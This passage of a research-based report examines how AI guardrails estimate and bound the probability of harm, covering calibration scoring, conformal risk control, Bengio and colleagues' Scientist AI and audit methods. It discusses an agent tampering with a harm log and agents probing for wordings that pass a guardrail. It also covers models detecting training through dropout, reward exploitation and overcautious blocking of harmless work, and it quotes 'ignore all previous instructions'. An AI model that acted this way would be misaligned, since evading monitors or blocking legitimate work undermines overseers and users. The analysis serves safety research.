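| AI misbehavior, all benchmarks pooled | 0.047 | Guo and colleagues |
| Broad mix from ten fields | 0.053 | Duan and colleagues |
| Will the Nasdaq-100 fall? | 0.10 | Zając and Dyrek |
| Problems that require computation | 0.138 | *StartLux-Decision* |
| AI misbehavior, typical single benchmark | 0.168 | Guo and colleagues |

The studies used slightly different methods, but the range is wide enough that calling a model "well calibrated" means little without saying what it was tested on. This applies to other models too. On the broad benchmark, Duan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.116 for GPT-6-Luna and 0.131 for GPT-6-Sol, both with reasoning turned off, even though both answered more questions correctly than Jev. The lowest ECE, 0.015, came from a model that Duan and colleagues had trained themselves.

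Jev did particularly badly on rare events. Zając and Dyrek also asked it for the chance that the index would fall by more than 10% in four weeks. Historically this has happened after about 4% of weeks, but Jev's estimates averaged 16% to 24%. An average of 20% instead of 4% inflates the odds sixfold. If Jev inflates the odds by the same factor in every estimate, someone who set a limit of 10% would in practice refuse anything with an actual risk above about 1.8%.

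Zając and Dyrek corrected the error by shifting all of Jev's estimates by the same amount on the logit scale, so that their average was close to the historical frequency. On the simpler question of whether the index would fall at all, this cut the ECE from 0.10 to 0.015. Fitting a correction to recent outcomes made the forecasts worse, probably because there were too few outcomes to learn from. Such a shift works when people know the base rate, as they do for stock markets, which have decades of records. Nobody has a comparable record for a new AI agent. When Guo and colleagues tried to infer the base rate from Jev's own scores, without any labels, the corrected scores were worse at detecting misbehavior than the originals.

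### Rewarding honest confidence

The training method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* attacks the problem at its source. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the first term averages p and the squared penalty averages p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The expected reward is therefore

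p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted square is zero only when q equals p, so the reward is highest when the model states its confidence honestly. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward matter. With the penalty alone, an honest answer that is 60% likely to be right would receive an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive none. Adding the point for correctness gives the honest answer an average score of 0.36 and the wrong one 0. The log score would not work here, because the honest answer would average 0.60 − 0.67, or about −0.07, while the deliberately wrong answer would still score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the scheme works with any proper scoring rule whose penalty is bounded, if the reward for correctness is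 large enough. An estimator that judges somebody else's action cannot choose whether the action is harmful, so it can safely train on a scoring rule alone, including the log score, as long as people score every estimate.

The table shows their results for the model trained on questions with missing evidence and for several other ways of getting a confidence figure. The right-hand column is an average over six kinds of question that the model was not trained on.

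| Source of the confidence figure | ECE, same kind of question | ECE, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after training on correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities of that model | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Probe on that model's internal state | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Separate language model trained to judge its answers | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Stated, after training on correctness and confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

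The new reward barely reduced accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%). Telling the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. But calibration transferred poorly to new questions. The probe did well on familiar questions but failed on others, and even the best method was off by 21 percentage points on questions it hadn't trained on. A developer who tested calibration only on the training task would greatly overestimate how well calibrated the model is on other tasks.

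Later work has mostly refined the method. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that for a model choosing among fixed options, reinforcement learning with this type of reward follows the same gradient as direct training on the Brier score, but with more noise. It recommends direct training when the right answers are known, and reinforcement learning when people see only the result of the option taken. *SanSi* (2026) nevertheless found somewhat lower calibration error with reinforcement learning in all three of its repeated runs, for example 0.071 compared with 0.100. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studied a wider family of rewards, in which the bonus for correctness can depend on the stated confidence, and found that models exploited the reward on practical datasets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026)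 notes that the reward encourages calibration but does not guarantee it.

### Why small risks barely register

The incentive to report accurately is also weakest where limits are strictest. Suppose an action has a 1% risk, the limit is 0.5%, and the estimator reports 0.1%. The error lets the action through, but it raises the expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Reporting 60% when the true risk is 50% raises the score by 0.01, about 120 times as much, so training will mostly correct errors like the latter.

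Training corrects this underestimate only weakly and irregularly. In 99 of every 100 such cases no harm occurs, and the estimate of 0.1% scores slightly better than the correct 1%. A training batch of 64 such cases contains no harm 53% of the time, and each of those batches pushes the estimate further down.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) helps to explain why the penalty is so small. It shows that the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* equals twice the score a model would earn by answering or abstaining, averaged evenly over all confidence thresholds. The same arithmetic applies to risk limits. Reporting a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% leads to a wrong decision only when the limit lies between those figures, which is less than 1% of the range from 0 to 1. Someone who sets a limit of 0.5% regards the harm as 199 times as large as the benefit. If they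 wrongly allow a 1% risk, they lose, on average, as much as they would gain from a harmless action (0.01 × 199 − 0.99 = 1). The Brier score gives a limit of 0.5% no more weight than a limit of 50%, and it scales harm and benefit to add up to 1, which shrinks this loss to 0.005.

The log score does better because it weights each limit t in the same average by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a limit of 0.1% counts about 250 times as much as a limit of 50%. Reporting 0.1% when the risk is 1% adds about 0.014 to the expected penalty, not far below the 0.020 for reporting 60% when the risk is 50%. But a single harm after a very low estimate can produce an enormous penalty, so developers sometimes clip the score by treating every estimate below some floor as if it were at the floor. With a floor of 1%, reporting 0.1% would add no penalty, and the log score would lose its advantage. Even without clipping, a penalty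 of 0.014 is small, and the estimator still needs enough examples of harm to learn from.

Benchmarks that average Brier scores have the same weakness. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate and 50 about coin-flip events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is somewhat good at the coin flips gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. The first forecaster is still the better estimator for someone guarding against rare disasters.

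Average calibration error is no better a guide. Even Duan and colleagues' expected calibration error of 0.015 is an average error of 1.5 percentage points, which exceeds a 1% limit.

A developer who knows the risk limit can train a model for it directly. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for the share of questions it can answer while keeping its errors within chosen tolerances. The training also included a Brier reward for each answer, but removing it did little harm and sometimes helped. However, training for one tolerance makes the estimates less suitable for another, so the threshold is harder to change without retraining the model.

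### Checking the estimates at the limit

Correcting probability estimates after training can improve their average score while making decisions worse. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested language models on predicting sepsis, stomach cancer and leukemia outcomes. The raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and recalibration brought their Brier scores close to those of conventional models. But one common method, Platt scaling, compressed the probabilities into a narrow range, and for two of the three diseases, net benefit at the thresholds doctors might use was lower than before correction.

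An estimator is threshold-calibrated if its average estimate for the cases it puts below the limit matches the share of those cases that turn out harmful, and the same holds for the cases above the limit. People can then predict how many harmful actions a limit will allow. If 10,000 allowed actions have an average estimate of 0.3%, about 30 of them will do harm.

This doesn't guarantee that the system allows the right actions. Half of those 10,000 might have an estimate of 0.1% and a true risk of 0.5%, and the other half the reverse, and the total would still be correct. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that if an estimator satisfies the condition at every threshold, nobody could make better decisions by stretching or shifting its estimates while keeping their order.

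If people know only the maximum error of the risk estimates, they may want to use a different threshold. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) analyzes how to choose it. When the acceptable risk is low, a cautious threshold can be very restrictive. For example, if the estimates may be up to one percentage point too low, only an estimate of 0% guarantees a true risk of 1% or less.

Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), extends the idea to several outcomes and actions. It requires that a given group of decision-makers cannot distinguish the predicted probabilities from the true ones by their losses. With two outcomes (harm or no harm) and two actions (allow or block), this amounts to threshold calibration at every limit. It becomes useful when there are several kinds of harm, or when the system can also ask the user.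 The data needed to make every predicted set of probabilities correct grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, but the data needed for decision calibration grows much more slowly if the decision-makers choose among a limited number of actions.

In tests on skin lesions and everyday images, decision calibration led to better decisions than existing methods. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the computation can still be impractical with many outcomes, even when there are only two actions. The guarantee also covers only the decisions people had in mind, and it assumes that future cases resemble the ones used for the correction. A forecaster can also satisfy decision calibration and still withhold information to steer a decision.

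### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2022) chooses a cut-off that keeps the average harm within a limit, instead of correcting the estimates. The estimator doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good, because a bad one only makes the system block more harmless actions.

Suppose people have n past actions and know which were harmful, including those a guard would have blocked. They choose the laxest cut-off for which

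(harmful actions allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 999 past actions and a 1% limit, the cut-off may let through at most nine harmful ones. The chance that the next action is both harmful and allowed is then at most 1%, averaged over the possible sets of past actions. The phone agent's harm budget, described earlier, has the same form.

Because of the extra 1 in the formula, people cannot set a limit below 1/(n + 1). A 1% limit needs at least 99 past actions, and a limit of one in a million needs 999,999. That is about a third of what the 3/p rule requires, because conformal risk control limits the risk only on average, while the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence about the true risk. After 99 actions without harm, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

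The method also allows as much risk as the human-set limit permits. If only 8 of the 999 past actions were harmful, it allows every action, even if the estimator could have identified all eight harmful ones. As with groups of patients, the average can hide a much higher risk in one group of actions, such as those that use a new tool. Xu et al. note that such guarantees do not ensure protection during rare extreme events.

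The guarantee depends on three assumptions. Past and future cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A stricter cut-off must never increase the loss in any case. And, as *NL2RCtrl* (2026) states, the strictest cut-off must meet the limit. An AI agent could violate all three. An update to the agent changes the actions it proposes, blocking one action might lead it to try a worse one, and blocking everything is not safe if the agent is in the middle of a bank transfer.

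Recent work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies risk control to how an agent chooses its actions, since many losses have no cut-off to adjust. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) limits the average loss in the worst cases instead of in all cases. It found that training a model with the guarantee in mind worked much better than adding the guarantee afterward. The guarantee still requires exchangeable cases.

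Experiments suggest that this assumption often fails when a guard moves to a new setting. Guo and colleagues found that Jev's scores ranked misbehavior well on most benchmarks, but no single cut-off suited them all. Choosing a new cut-off from ten labeled cases raised the typical F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.71 to 0.79. But it slightly lowered the score on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels, so ten cases may be too few.

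*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), which applied probes to language models that were choosing actions, reports a more extreme failure. One probe ranked every unsafe case above every safe one, but its decisions were no better than guessing with the cut-off it had inherited. Resetting the cut-off with 24 labeled cases raised its accuracy to 97%. Those 24 cases were enough to separate two groups that were already far apart, but they are too few to support any limit below 4% under conformal risk control.

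## Guardrails that compute an upper bound on the probability of harm

Conformal risk control keeps harm within a limit on average, as long as future actions resemble past ones. Bengio and colleagues want a guarantee for each action, including actions unlike any tried before. In their design, people set a limit C on the probability of harm. Before an AI agent acts, a guardrail calculates an upper bound that the true probability is very unlikely to exceed, and blocks the action if that bound is above C.

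The design belongs to a broader program called "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. Bengio and colleagues summarize the program as having three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks actions against the specification. Tests can't provide such guarantees, because nobody can try every input, and a system that passes may still behave badly on untested inputs. The guardrail is a verifier with an easier task, since it has to assess only the action the agent proposes.

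### Which theories count

In the committee of theories described earlier, the highest risk estimate is safe to use because one of the theories must be right. But real theories are not equally plausible, and a guardrail that blocked an action whenever any theory, however far-fetched, implied too high a risk would block everything. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for choosing which theories to consider.

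Bayes' rule provides the plausibilities. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which rises or falls to a posterior weight according to how well the theory predicts the data.

For independent data, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the risk it gives the action, then uses the risk estimate from the theory with the largest product. Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and put the risk at 1%, 5% and 8%. The products are 0.6%, 1.5% and 0.8%, so the guardrail uses 5%.

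With enough independent data, the true theory ends up with the most weight, provided its prior weight was above zero. The theory that the guardrail picks then has no more weight than the true one, but its weight times its estimated risk is at least as large, so its risk estimate must be at least as high. In the example, 5% is high enough if the 1% or the 5% theory is true, but too low if the 8% theory is true, because that theory doesn't yet have the most weight. Bengio and colleagues prove that some amount of data is enough but not how much, so nobody can use their theorem to tell whether a particular guardrail has enough.

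An agent's data are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The general result drops the assumption of independence and relies on the fact that evidence rarely reduces the true theory's weight by a large factor. The chance that this weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior value is at most δ. For instance, if the true theory starts at 1%, the chance that its weight ever drops below 0.05% is at most 5%.

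The guardrail therefore ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest risk estimate among the theories it keeps as its own. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory, so its estimate is never below the true risk.

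The probability δ that the guarantee fails covers the agent's whole run, so it doesn't grow with each action. But if the guarantee fails, nothing limits the risk. With C at 1% and δ at 5%, the chance of harm at a given step could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Keeping it below 2% with the same C requires a δ of about 1%.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a ten-armed bandit, a toy problem modeled on a slot machine. Each arm has its own mix of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has. The agent has to work out the list from noisy rewards. Each of the 1,024 possible lists counts as a theory.

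If a single reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps. The agent favors arms that it expects to give high rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues chose this setup to imitate cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of C.

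| Figure compared with C | Result |
|---|---|
| True risk (a benchmark that no real guardrail could use) | Almost no explosions at low C, many at 10% |
| Weighted average of all theories | No explosions at low C, frequent at higher C |
| Independent-data bound | Very cautious, like the general bound with a low α |
| General bound | Nearly everything blocked at low α, frequent explosions at high α |

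Even the guardrail that used the true risk allowed many explosions at C = 10%, because the limit applies to each step and the risk adds up over 25 steps. With α close to 1, the general bound keeps only the most plausible theory, so it doesn't account for uncertainty. With α in the middle of the range, it performed much like the weighted average, with sometimes fewer and sometimes more explosions.

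Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the general bound was at least as high as the true risk. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when the true risk was 50%, a high α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall figure came from safer actions, so someone who checked only that figure would miss the errors that matter most.

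The theorem's guarantee applies only at the lowest of these α settings, where the guardrail blocked nearly everything. Each list has a prior weight of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.005%, and there is no guarantee when α is above about 0.1%.

The experiment's design also favored the weighted average. The hidden lists came from the same distribution as the agent's prior, so the average was guaranteed to be calibrated. An upper bound should help most when the prior gives the true theory too little weight, and the experiment didn't include that case.

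### Settings that the person choosing C may never see

Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files, and the guardrail is considering four theories about them.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Risk of serious harm | Counts if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 90% | 0.1% | (always counts) |
| They are spare backups | 8% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Another team's software reads them | 1.9% | 3% | 1.9% |
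| The payroll depends on them | 0.1% | 40% | 0.1% |

If people set the limit C at 1% and the data and theories stay the same, the guardrail's decision depends on α. When α is 5%, the highest estimate that counts is 0.5%, so the agent may delete the files. When α is 1%, that estimate is 3%, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. When α is 0.05%, the estimate is 40%, and the guardrail also blocks the deletion.

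The prior has a similar effect. If an engineer had given the theory about the other team's software half as much prior weight, its posterior weight would be just under 1%. With α at 1%, the guardrail would then drop that theory and lower its estimate from 3% to 0.5%.

An official who chooses C may never see either setting, because both look like technical details. But δ, which limits how large α can be, is the chance people are willing to take that the whole guarantee fails, and choosing it is as much a value judgment as choosing C. It is harder to say who should choose the prior. The prior is supposed to reflect what is plausible before the data come in, and experts can reasonably disagree about that. The theorem also requires α to be small relative to the prior weight of the *true* theory, and nobody knows that weight outside a toy problem.

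A good reason to keep α very low is that it helps the guardrail block tampering with the harm log. One theory might define harm as what actually happens to people, and another as whatever the log records. The two make identical predictions while the log works, so no amount of data from that period can favor the first. If the agent considers disabling the log, the first theory predicts certain harm and the second predicts none. If the first theory has only 0.1% of the weight, the weighted average risk is 0.1%, and the action passes a 1% limit. A guardrail with a low enough α would keep both theories and block the action. Bengio and colleagues show that, with such an α, both theories very probably remain in the set until the log first fails, so a guardrail could try to prevent the first act of tampering.

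### An estimator with nothing to gain

These bounds are useful only if the system that calculates them reports its estimates honestly. An estimator that favors one decision can steer people toward it even while its estimates stay calibrated. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train an estimator that has no incentive to steer people. The design, called Scientist AI, is centered on a predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement is true, based on a fixed dataset and a prior.

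Ordinary language models learn to continue text, so they learn to imitate the people who wrote it, including people who were lying or pursuing their own aims. The Scientist AI design tries to avoid this by labeling direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim somebody made. For example, when the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the dataset records only that the society wrote this in 2025. The predictor has to work out from all the evidence whether the claim is true.

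To teach the predictor to distinguish what is true from what people say, training makes it consider "X is true" as one possible explanation of why someone said X. When thousands of unconnected people say the same thing, a single fact should often explain their statements better than thousands of separate reasons. When asked whether an action will cause harm, the predictor should then estimate the harm rather than guess what a person would write about it. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that needs testing, especially in subjects where the data contain few direct facts. They suggest checking whether the estimates stay the same when testers paraphrase or translate the question.

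The other main requirement is that training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its predictions, since it could then gain by steering events, as in the bank-run example. Developers would therefore train Scientist AI only on data collected beforehand. They also couldn't choose between versions by how accurate each had been in use, because that would favor versions that made the world easier to predict. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

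Bengio and colleagues turn this into a mathematical condition called consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two possible futures are interchangeable under the prior, swapping them must not change the training. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecast influences the direction. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat up and down as mirror images around zero, so it can't push the number toward 7 from every starting point. It could still push the number toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Even with symmetric training, a predictor can make lopsided errors.

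Bengio and colleagues rule out selecting predictors based on what happened after deployment. This condition may be harder to maintain in a business than to assume in a proof, because a company that sells a guardrail would normally keep the version that works best for its customers. Somebody would have to stop the company from choosing versions this way.

### From an upper bound back to an average

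The guardrail in the new design uses the predictor to estimate the chance of harm if it releases an answer and the chance if it withholds it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer.

This guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, which averages over theories, instead of the highest estimate among plausible theories. A theory that predicts harm but has little weight can therefore barely change the estimate, as in the example of the disabled harm log. People can compensate by lowering the risk limit, but no single limit has the same effect as using the upper bound, because the gap between the average and the bound varies from one action to the next.

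The limit also applies to the increase in the logarithm of the odds, which makes it a limit on relative risk. If people set the limit at a doubling of the odds, the guardrail will block an answer that raises the risk from 1 to 3 in 10,000 but release one that raises it from 10% to 17%. Koessler and colleagues' argument for stating added risk in absolute terms applies here too.

Small increases can also accumulate. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of the same harm by 10%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise almost 14,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total increase over a whole deployment. The limit on single answers doesn't automatically keep the total within this second limit, so they say developers must check or assume that it does.

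### Why dangerous underestimates should be rare

A predictor trained this way will still be imperfect, and some imperfect predictors would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than the overall limit. They mainly argue that such predictors are rare, because serious harm usually requires many mistakes that fit together.

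They give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of otherwise similar predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 of those predictors would make all 10,000.

The mistakes might well not be independent. If a predictor has learned that slowly growing emotional dependence is harmless, that one flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and if 1% of predictors have the flaw, then 1% are dangerous. Multiplying the chances of the individual mistakes would then give far too low a figure. Bengio and colleagues say that their number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the case that only a tiny share of predictors are dangerous rests on a general argument that there are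 many ways to be wrong and few of them would help a particular harmful plan.

By the theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of accuracy before training. The other is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If the share were one in a billion and training multiplied it by at most 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

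The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people can't calculate either one directly. They expect the second to be small because training never rewards harmful effects, so it could favor dangerous predictors only by accident. Sampling networks at random won't determine the first number, since an untrained network almost never predicts as well as a trained one. Testers could instead train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that the first number is small, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

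Even a very small product would not give people a risk estimate to compare with C, because the theorem bounds the chance of getting a bad predictor, not the risk of any particular action.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem is about predictors that behave as if they had a hidden goal. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. The sepsis models had no goals, but anyone who read their scores as probabilities was still misled. A person who sets a 1% limit is equally exposed whether an estimate is too low by design or by mistake. The argument also covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't apply to an agent that could empty a bank account after one slightly low estimate.

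Bengio and colleagues also leave out people who misuse the system, questions designed to fool it, and larger agents built around it. Leaving out trick questions is a serious omission for a guardrail, since agents can learn which wordings pass. Labeling the data should help somewhat. LawZero points out that the predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as a record that someone wrote those words, though it says this needs more study. But labeling doesn't prevent an agent from describing a harmful plan in words that lead the predictor to underestimate the probability of harm.

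### Four objections

Both designs assume that the true theory has some prior weight. If it has none, the estimate can be too low no matter how much data arrives. Suppose the true risk is 50% but the only available theories give 40% and 60%. The evidence will alternately favor each theory indefinitely, and whenever it favors 40% strongly enough, the guardrail will drop the other theory and report 40%. Bengio and colleagues reply that natural language and computer code together can express every known scientific theory, so a prior over everything expressible in them should include the true one.

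That answers the objection in principle, but the weight could be tiny. The prior favors short descriptions exponentially. If each extra bit halves the weight, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down, or about 125 characters of text, would start at about 1 in 10^301. For the guarantee in the earlier design to hold, α would have to be even smaller. Data would eventually rule out most of the false theories that such a low α lets in, but not those that agree with the truth about everything seen so far and differ only about a new kind of action.

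A second difficulty is that nobody can calculate exact posterior weights over so many theories. A neural network would have to approximate them, and the proofs for the upper bounds don't cover its errors. Bengio and colleagues note that finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than approximating the weights. For the Scientist AI design, they expect confident errors to become rare as computing power grows, and they recommend wide safety margins and withholding an answer when uncertainty is large. But "rare" here means rare among the questions the predictor normally receives, and an agent that searches for the exceptions may find them more often.

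Neither design limits how overcautious the guardrail can be. Some simple theory may fit the data, however much there is, and still wrongly imply that a harmless action is harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behavior, so that the system learns what it can allow. Without something like this, users will press for a higher C when the guardrail blocks most of their work, or an engineer will raise α, which has much the same effect but attracts less attention. A guardrail can trade usefulness for safety, as the bandit's did, even if LawZero is right that its predictor has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Blocking is safe only where doing nothing is safe, and Bengio and colleagues say that other situations need a separate analysis.

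Finally, people have to define the harm. In the Scientist AI design, they would do so in ordinary language, and the predictor would spread its probability over the possible meanings, so a plausible harmful reading would raise the estimate. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims. They argue that an imperfect definition is good enough because it affects only the guardrail, and training never rewards the predictor for getting around it. However, the agent that the guardrail supervises may well be rewarded for getting around the definition, and the guardrail will estimate zero risk for any harm the definition omits.

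### From theory to products

The paper on Scientist AI contains no experiments, so the main test of these ideas is the bandit experiment, which tested the upper bound but not the new predictor. LawZero has published one experiment on ordinary language models that is relevant to how they might behave during training. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity at a particular sentence, and models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is also a common training technique, so a model might be able to use it to detect that it is being trained.

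LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that people can attach to existing commercial models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The design calls for a predictor that doesn't start from an existing language model, and building one would presumably be expensive. Bengio and colleagues suggest that retraining an existing model on labeled data could provide some early evidence, although such a model would start with the tendency to imitate that the design is meant to avoid.

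## Checking estimates from outside

To check a particular estimate, people need evidence that the estimator and its owner don't control, because neither a proof nor a careful training method can show that the estimate is right. The best evidence is what happened after each decision, but the threshold prevents people from observing much of it.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Statisticians call observed outcomes selective labels when a decision determined which outcomes people could observe. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) also gives the example of an employer, who sees how well a candidate works only after hiring them.

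Blocked actions produce no outcomes to check, so overestimates of risk stay hidden while underestimates can be discovered. Suppose the limit is 1%. An estimator reports 0.5% for a group of actions with a true risk of 3%, and 3% for another group with a true risk of 0.5%. The system allows the first group, and the resulting harms expose the error. It blocks the second group, so nobody learns that those actions were within the limit. Retraining on the allowed actions, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the naive solution, adds no information about the blocked ones. An estimator can therefore look well calibrated on every case anyone can check while it blocks much harmless work.

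Bail decisions have the same problem. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that if the court detains the defendant, no one can observe whether they would have done either.

A hospital can observe a patient's outcome, but treatment may have changed it. Suppose an alert fires when the estimated risk of harm reaches 15%, a group of patients has a 20% risk without treatment, and the treatment that follows the alert halves that risk. The records will then show harm in 10% of the group. If the hospital recalibrates the model to match those records, the estimate will drop to 10%, the alerts will stop, and the risk will go back up to 20%.

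Statistics can fill only part of the gap. A common correction gives extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones. With a strict threshold, however, all cases above it are missing, so no observed case can stand in for them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree, though this could copy any mistake the experts share.

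A decision-maker may also know things that aren't in the data, such as how a defendant behaved in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that for some measures of error, the data then give a range for the algorithm's performance instead of a single figure.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreement between decision-makers. If one lender refuses applicants above a 5% risk and another refuses those above 8%, the second lender's records show whether applicants between 5% and 8% repaid. This works only if similar applicants go to both lenders, and it provides no outcomes for people whom every lender refuses.

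### Letting some cases through

People can test the estimates directly by allowing a small random share of the actions above the limit and counting how many do harm. Suppose a system has blocked many actions with estimated risks of about 5%, and people allow 100 of them at random. If the estimates are right, about five will do harm, and the chance that no more than one will is only 4%. If the true risk is 0.5%, that chance is 91%. Allowing 100 actions would therefore probably expose a tenfold overestimate.

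Releasing a blocked action to test its risk estimate loses more on average the further its true risk is above the limit. With a 1% limit, releasing an action with a true risk of 1.2% loses the value of 0.2 harmless actions on average, while releasing one with a true risk of 40% loses the value of 39. It makes sense to release mostly actions rated just above the limit, where each test loses little on average and even a small error changes the decision. But an estimator that wrongly rated harmless actions at 40% could then go undetected for a long time.

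Random release is a bad idea when a single harm would be irreversible and would outweigh anything people could learn. In such cases people can ask independent reviewers to judge a random sample of blocked actions, or run the actions in a simulation. Neither method reveals the real outcome, and a reviewer may make the same errors as the estimator, while a simulation may leave out whatever made the action dangerous.

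Hospitals have gentler options than withholding alerts at random. They can run a new model silently before anyone acts on it, as Mass General Brigham did with the sepsis model, or compare patients just above and just below the threshold, as researchers did at Stanford.

### How many cases an audit needs

Allowed actions need checking too, because some harms go unnoticed unless somebody looks for them. Suppose auditors take a random sample of 500 allowed actions with estimates just under a 1% limit, and investigate what each one did. The auditors should find about 5 harmful actions if the estimates are right, and about 15 if the true risk is 3%. The table shows how often they would raise an alarm, depending on how many harmful actions they must find before raising one.

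| Harms needed for an alarm | True risk 1% (false alarm) | True risk 2% | True risk 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13% | 78% | 98% |
| 10 or more | 3% | 54% | 93% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 30% | 82% |

An alarm at 10 is a reasonable compromise for catching a threefold error, but it misses a doubling almost half the time. Auditors would need roughly 1,500 cases to catch a doubling about as reliably. Stricter limits also require more cases. Catching a threefold error takes about 5,000 cases at a limit of 0.1% and 50,000 at 0.01%.

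The cases used to check the estimates have to come from near the limit. In a sample of all allowed actions, most estimates might be around 0.01%. Even if the true risks were three times as high, 500 such actions would probably cause no harm, so the sample would probably not reveal the error.

Two practical problems make real audits less reliable than the figures in the table. If auditors repeat the test every month, an accurate estimator has about a one-in-three chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. If they recognize only 60% of the harms, a true risk of 3% will look like 1.8%, and the chance of catching it will fall from 93% to about 41%.

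### The Basel backtest

Banking supervisors apply the same arithmetic to value at risk, the daily trading loss that a bank expects to exceed on 1% of days. They count exceptions, the days when the bank lost more than that, over a period of 250 days. Up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The probabilities in the table come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

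| True share of days with an exception | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee rejected a single cut-off because none would reliably both pass accurate models and fail inaccurate ones. A model with three times the stated rate of exceptions still stays out of the red zone 78% of the time. Because of this uncertainty, a result in the amber zone raises the bank's capital requirement while the supervisor asks for more information.

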